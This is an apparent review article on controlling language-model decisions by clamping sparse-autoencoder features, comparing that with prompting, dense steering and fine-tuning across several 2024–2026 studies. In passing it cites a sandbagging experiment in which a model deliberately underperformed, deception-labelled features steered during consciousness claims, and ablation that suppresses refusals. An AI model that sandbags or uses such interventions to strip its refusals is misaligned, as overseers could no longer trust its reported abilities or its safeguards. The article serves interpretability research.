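*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows or resists a false claim. Each prompt describes a situation in a named country and misstates the local custom. For example, a prompt might include the false claim that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the documented custom is to set them aside. The model then gives advice in its own words, and two other language models judge whether the advice fits the real custom.

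In Qwen 3.5 27B, a single SAE feature at layer 34 predicted well whether an answer resisted the false claim. Given one answer that resisted and one that did not, the most predictive feature from that layer onwards ranked them correctly 83% to 87% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for a probe using the model's whole activation. The layer 34 feature was active on 89% of the answers that resisted and 37% of those that did not.

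Clamping the feature had almost no effect. The researchers set it to zero or to a high value at every token after the user's message and judged 200 answers under each condition.

| Intervention | Answers that resisted the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature set to zero | 46.2% |
| Feature set to a high value | 49.5% |
| Feature set to three times that value | 49.5% |
| Random feature set to a high value | 46.0% |
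| Random feature set to three times that value | 44.8% |

At the high value, the feature raised resistance by 3.5 percentage points more than the random feature did, with a 95% interval of 0 to 7. Tripling the value increased the difference to 4.8 points, but only because the random feature lowered resistance slightly. This small advantage is uncertain because the comparison used only one random feature.

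The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of answers, so the clamp was strong enough to affect the text. They did not seem to damage the model's advice in general. When the prompt stated the real custom, about 97% of answers still fitted it under every intervention.

The feature may come too late in the network. In a separate experiment, Arif and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the false claim with the average representation of the surrounding text. This raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5% when done before layer 24, but only to 54.5% when done after layer 36. By layer 34, the claim had probably already influenced much of the model's state, and the feature may have reflected a decision that many other directions also carried. If so, clamping the feature would leave those other directions in place.

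### Clamping without an SAE in a cooperation game

The smoothest control over a decision came from a dense direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. On the test prompts, the model gave "Cooperate" 39% of the probability and "Defect" 61%, counting only those two words.

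The direction v is the average difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts at layer 22. Clamping it resembles clamping a feature, except that the current value comes from a projection onto the direction instead of an SAE encoder:

x′ = x + (c − x · v)v

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied this only at the final token of the prompt. As they raised c from −30 to +30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925. This is much stronger control than any of the SAE tests achieved, but it does not show how well SAE features work.

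The original direction clearly affects the choice, but it was difficult to reproduce. The experimenters repeated the extraction that supposedly produced it on three new sets of prompts. The three resulting directions were almost identical to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.978, but nearly at right angles to the original. Clamping along the new direction raised the probability of "Cooperate" to at most 0.51, even at c = +30.

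The evidence that the text stayed fluent consists of eight-token continuations. At c = +30, when "Cooperate" had a probability of 0.926 in that run, the model wrote "Please make a decision, and we", which is fluent but not an answer. The unclamped model also made no choice and wrote another request for a response. The prompts lacked the model's chat format, which may be why it continued the instructions instead of replying.

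The high probability comes from comparing only "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it doesn't show that the model would have written either word. In a related experiment, the researchers added the direction at every token in three layers, and the model wrote broken fragments in capital letters while its probability of "Cooperate" was still 0.818. The clamp at the final token avoided this damage, but the published continuations do not show that it changed a written choice.

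### Deception features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt that directs its attention to its own processing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. During the reply, they steered SAE features whose labels related to deception or role-play, adding multiples of the features' directions rather than clamping them.

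According to a summary by AE Studio, the company where the three researchers work, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of replies when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made them more common, not less.

Berg and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they steered random combinations of the deception and role-play features. This can show that the effect does not depend on one particular combination, but it is not a random-feature control. Every feature still came from the chosen group, so the test cannot show what steering unrelated features would have done. In the other, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to see whether the features affect honesty more generally. A change in truthfulness would make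 the deception label more plausible, but it would not show that the model's claims about itself are true.

The suppressed features may not have represented deception at all, according to a post on Habr, a technology blogging site. A single blog post is a weak source, but other evidence supports the objection. In the sandbagging test described earlier, which used the same model, steering a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons worked almost as well as steering one labelled as misrepresentation of ability. A feature's label is therefore weak evidence of why steering it changes an answer.

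The result could also arise if the features favour denial, or simply the word "No". One could test this with control questions about the model's own state that have a known answer of "No" and similar starting margins.

Incoherence is unlikely to explain the higher figure, since at least 96% of those replies were clear enough to count as affirmative. The 16% figure is more ambiguous because, without separate counts, the remaining 84% could include both denials and unusable replies.

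### The tests compared

The studies use different outcomes, so the effects in the table are not on a common scale.

| Study and decision | Ranking | Intervention | Effect | Control | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues: "True" or "False" | Probe contribution including activation; probe alignment and gradient together | Ablate 16 features | 17.6% and 12.1% of answers flipped | Random features, probably mostly inactive: 0.8% | All answers were one of the two words |
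| *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*: multiple choice | Probes, format screening and direct logit attribution | Ablate, set to average or raise one feature | 0.189% of wrong answers corrected at question and options | Random active features: 0.058% | Compared answer letters only |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan: yes/no on X-rays | Difference between two wordings | Clamp one feature to zero | Inconsistent answers fell from 15.6% to 10.8% | One feature of similar activation: 15.4% | Excluded answers they could not parse |
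| Arif and colleagues: follow or resist a false custom | Prediction of resistance | Clamp one feature to a high value | Resistance rose from 46.2% to 49.5% | One random feature: 46.0% | Two judges read full answers |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos: cooperate or defect | None; dense direction | Clamp at the final token | Probability of "Cooperate" ranged from 0.000 to 0.925 | Re-extracted direction: at most 0.51 | Eight-token continuations |
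| Berg and colleagues: claim to be conscious | Labels related to deception and role-play | Add or subtract several features | 96% affirmative when suppressed, 16% when amplified | Random mixtures of the same features | 84% of replies under amplification could be denials or unusable |

Among the tests of SAE features, the multiple-choice audit had the strictest random control and found the smallest effect. Better controls might not eliminate the other effects, because the tests also differed in other ways. The audit changed one feature at a time and tested mostly confident wrong answers, while Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features together. Running both interventions on the same questions, with active random features as the control, would show how much of the gap comes from the number of features.

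The clearest results also come from removing features, but a user who wants a particular answer will often need to strengthen a feature that is weak or absent. Arif and colleagues tested strengthening most directly, and their clamp changed about 3% of answers. Strengthening features in the audit rarely flipped an answer either. Berg and colleagues report a much larger effect from steering in both directions, but they did not use unrelated features as a control, so it is unclear how much of that effect is specific to the features they chose.

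## Clamping compared with prompting, dense steering and fine-tuning

Changing the prompt, adding a dense direction and fine-tuning are all simpler ways to control a model's decision than clamping, and telling a model to answer "Yes" usually works. In most published comparisons, prompting beats SAE steering or does less damage, but most of these comparisons graded free text. On multiple-choice answers, SAE steering has done about as well as dense steering and fine-tuning.

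### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | What it needs beforehand | Cost while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | An instruction, sometimes worked examples | Extra tokens to process |
| Dense steering | The activation, along one direction | Contrasting examples, with one run of the model on each | One vector addition per token |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Examples of the wanted answers and a training run | Little or none |
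| Clamping | The activations of chosen features | An SAE for that layer and examples for ranking its features | One dot product and one vector addition per feature and token |

Of the four methods, only prompting needs no access to the model's activations or weights. A common version of fine-tuning, called LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them by training far fewer numbers. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original.

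Clamping takes little compute to run but a lot of data and compute to prepare. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) describes SAEs as extremely demanding in both, with no guarantee that the dictionary will contain the feature a user wants. Published SAEs such as Gemma Scope remove the need to train one, but only for the models they cover.

### AxBench

The AxBench benchmark, published in January 2025, set the terms of the debate. Wu and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions and tried to make each reply include an unrelated concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the 0-to-2 ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency:

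score = 3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Two replies that Jørgensen and Hansen published with their ratings illustrate the scoring. When asked for the French for "good evening", a model steered with an alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The reply got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave a score of 1.5. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a China feature described Beijing. That reply got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so it scored 0.

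Averaged over two layers in each model, the AxBench scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Dense steering (difference in means) | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.165 |

Clamping the SAE feature scored lower than prompting, training and even a dense direction made by subtracting one average activation from another. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their objection matters for judging how well SAEs describe a model, but not for a user who just wants the best result.

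### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench tested SAEs with poor labels. Wu and colleagues used descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for features active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best matches.

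With these features, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, and on several of the eleven forums it was level with it. Prompting still did better. The two setups differed in more than their labels:

| | AxBench | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written feature descriptions | Tags chosen by people |
| Features | Features that already had descriptions | The 50 best matches to the tags |
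| Intervention | Mainly addition | Clamping at every token |
| Strength | One value for all features, according to the reply | Chosen separately for each feature |
| LoRA score | Measured on AxBench's concepts | Copied from AxBench |

The last row weakens the claim that SAEs have caught up with LoRA. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, probably because a one-word tag is easier to work into a reply than a long description. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it on the new concepts.

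Easier concepts don't explain the whole gain. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting was wide with the old labels but almost closed with the new ones. The remaining gap in the overall score must therefore come mostly from fluency and instruction-following. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune it, but it did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

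The pipeline also starts from the concepts that the SAE represents best, whereas a user starts from a decision and may find no suitable feature for it. The reply therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, which agrees with the gains that Arad and colleagues got from selecting features. It doesn't show that an SAE can steer whatever a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

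### Formats and arithmetic

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single SAE features with dense directions on tasks whose outputs a program can check. Each dense direction was the average change in the model's activations when the prompt included an instruction or worked examples. Both methods added their direction to the activation, without clamping. The table shows the share of correct outputs from two versions of Gemma 2 9B.

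| Task | SAE feature | Dense direction | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON, a data format | 43.9% | 97.6% | 67.1% (adding the word "JSON") |
| Reply in lower case | 92.2% | 95.6% | 80.0% (instruction) |
| Reply in capitals | 81.6% | 65.5% | 70.1% (instruction) |
| GSM8K arithmetic | 52.2% | 58.7% | 69.7% (eight worked examples) |
| SVAMP arithmetic | 70.8% | 56.0% | 80.6% (eight worked examples) |

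Neither SAE steering nor dense steering was consistently better. SAE steering did better with capitals and on SVAMP, where dense steering lowered accuracy from an unsteered 64.7%. On GSM8K with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the SAE feature reached 18.9% and the dense direction 13.0%, but simply starting the answer with the word "Since" reached 18.4%, so the feature may have done little more than supply that word.

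At a constant high strength, the 2B model wrote only "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy was to steer strongly at first and reduce the strength with each new token. This protects a long solution, but in a yes/no test it would help only with the explanation after the one-word answer, because the first token is still steered at full strength.

### The cost in coherence

Bhalla and colleagues measured how much coherence each method loses as it becomes more effective. They steered four models towards ten topics, such as yoga and coffee, on 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with those of blinded human raters at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

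In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, every form of internal steering gave a worse combination of success and coherence than prompting. SAE features needed larger changes to the activation than the best methods did, which they attribute mainly to inaccurate labels. One feature labelled "coffee" sometimes represented beans. But their SAE method also dropped the error term, so clamping that keeps it might have done better.

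The most successful internal method used the logit lens to push the activation towards the topic word, which is an advantage when success means that the word appears. For a yes/no question, the equivalent would be to push towards the word "Yes", which could flip many answers without changing the model's judgement on any of the questions.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses SAE features and their strengths from a written request. They asked for 14 styles, such as "humorous" or "professional", while Llama models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o mini rated style and coherence, each on a scale up to 5.

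| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. It did the least damage but also changed very little. On the 70B model, it raised the style score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. The prompts only added the requested style to the question, whereas AxBench used a language model to write forceful instructions for each concept. A stronger prompt, or a weaker setting of Auto Steer, would have made the comparison more informative.

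Replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy comes from missing answers rather than changed ones. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. The published accuracy doesn't show whether the model chose wrong answers or failed to choose. A yes/no test scored this way would have the same problem as one that counts gibberish as a flip.

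### From free text to decisions

AxBench, the reply to it and the study by Bhalla and colleagues all measured free text. Xie checked the text's format or the numbers in it. Sprejer and colleagues measured decisions, but only as a side effect of steering style.

Results on free text only partly carry over to yes/no answers. Putting a concept into a paragraph usually requires steering many tokens, and each damaged token can affect the next. Changing a one-word answer only requires moving the decision margin across zero once, so weaker steering may be enough. Free-text tests therefore probably overstate the damage needed to change a short answer. But a feature can get a high concept score by adding words associated with it, which doesn't necessarily affect any decision.

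Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, steered decisions directly. They looked for features whose activation during the model's response correlated with correct answers. Their main version added the most strongly correlated feature from each layer, at its average activation on correct answers. The table gives accuracy on Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | MMLU | BBQ, context settles the answer | BBQ, context doesn't settle it |
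|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2% | 75.4% | 59.5% |
| SAE features | 55.5% | 76.5% | 62.1% |
| Dense steering | 55.1% | 76.3% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The large gaps between methods on AxBench do not appear here. The differences between SAE features and dense steering are well within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning reached almost the same MMLU accuracy as the SAE features but changed 2,724 answers, compared with 879. Of the changed answers, 41% became wrong after fine-tuning and 21% after SAE steering, which implies about 1,100 newly wrong answers compared with 185. SAE steering therefore has an advantage over fine-tuning for someone who wants to leave the model's other decisions alone. Dense steering may share this advantage, since it also adds a fixed push without retraining the model.

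Part of the gain may come from better-formed answers, since many of the features selected for multiple-choice tasks concern structured output. When Cho and colleagues let the model write freely on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, features selected on MMLU raised accuracy from 14.0% to 19.7%. In the main test, where the unsteered model scored 30.4%, features selected for MMLU-Pro raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. The higher starting score suggests that the main test restricted the model to valid answers, which left less for format features to improve.

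The method aims to get more correct answers by adding the same adjustment on every question, so its results don't show that a user could turn a particular "No" into a "Yes". It also lowered average accuracy on GSM8K, a longer task, from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

An earlier test came closer to a yes/no decision. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024) used sentences in which a model must choose between two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to its title, SAE features steered this choice as well as features learned with labels for the task. The task has a simple structure that researchers already understood well, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that depend on knowledge or judgement.

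Other direct comparisons favour the simpler methods. In the sandbagging test, one sentence in the prompt restored about three times as much of the lost accuracy as the best SAE feature did. Dense steering also beat SAE ablation on refusals when Luo and colleagues applied both in the same layer at equal disturbance. To control a decision, it therefore makes sense to try a prompt first, then a dense direction if the prompt fails and contrasting examples are available.

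### What clamping offers instead

A prompt that changes an answer reveals little about how the model reached it, because the new words can affect every layer. Fine-tuning has the same problem because it changes many weights at once. If ablating one feature changes the answer and ablating similar active features doesn't, the experiment has identified a part of the model's state that affected the answer. In the chest X-ray study, this kind of test linked some of the model's contradictions to a feature for formal wording. An instruction to answer consistently might also have reduced the contradictions, but without revealing that link.

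The explanation is only as good as the evidence for what the feature represents. Xie's best feature for writing in capitals, for example, had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. Steering can help correct such labels. Jørgensen and Hansen see this as a use for SAEs in research even where prompting gives better control.

Clamping can also be conditional. Ablation is conditional by nature, since it does nothing when the feature is inactive. A tester can restrict any other clamp in the same way by choosing a threshold t:

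if f > t: x′ = x + (c − f)d

otherwise: x′ = x

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions involve the decision a user wants to change, and that the relevant feature exceeds the threshold on 45 of those and on 19 of the other 950. The conditional clamp then changes the model's state on 64 questions, while a constant push changes it on all 1,000. If each intervention spoils 5% of the answers to unrelated questions where it changes the state, the conditional clamp spoils about one answer and the constant push about 48.

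This benefit depends on how well the feature detects the right inputs. In the study of local customs, for example, the feature was also active on more than a third of the answers that did not resist the false claim, so a clamp that relied on it would often act when it shouldn't. A conditional clamp also can't switch on a feature that isn't already active. An intervention can be made conditional without an SAE, by using a probe to determine when to apply a dense direction or add a sentence to the prompt.

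Even on the right inputs, changing one feature can disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tried to predict, from easily computed statistics about each feature, whether the feature's effect keeps the same direction across contexts and how far the change spreads to other features. Both were partly predictable, but the useful statistics differed between models and SAEs. A tester could use such predictions to discard unpromising features early, but would have to find the useful statistics again for each new model and SAE.
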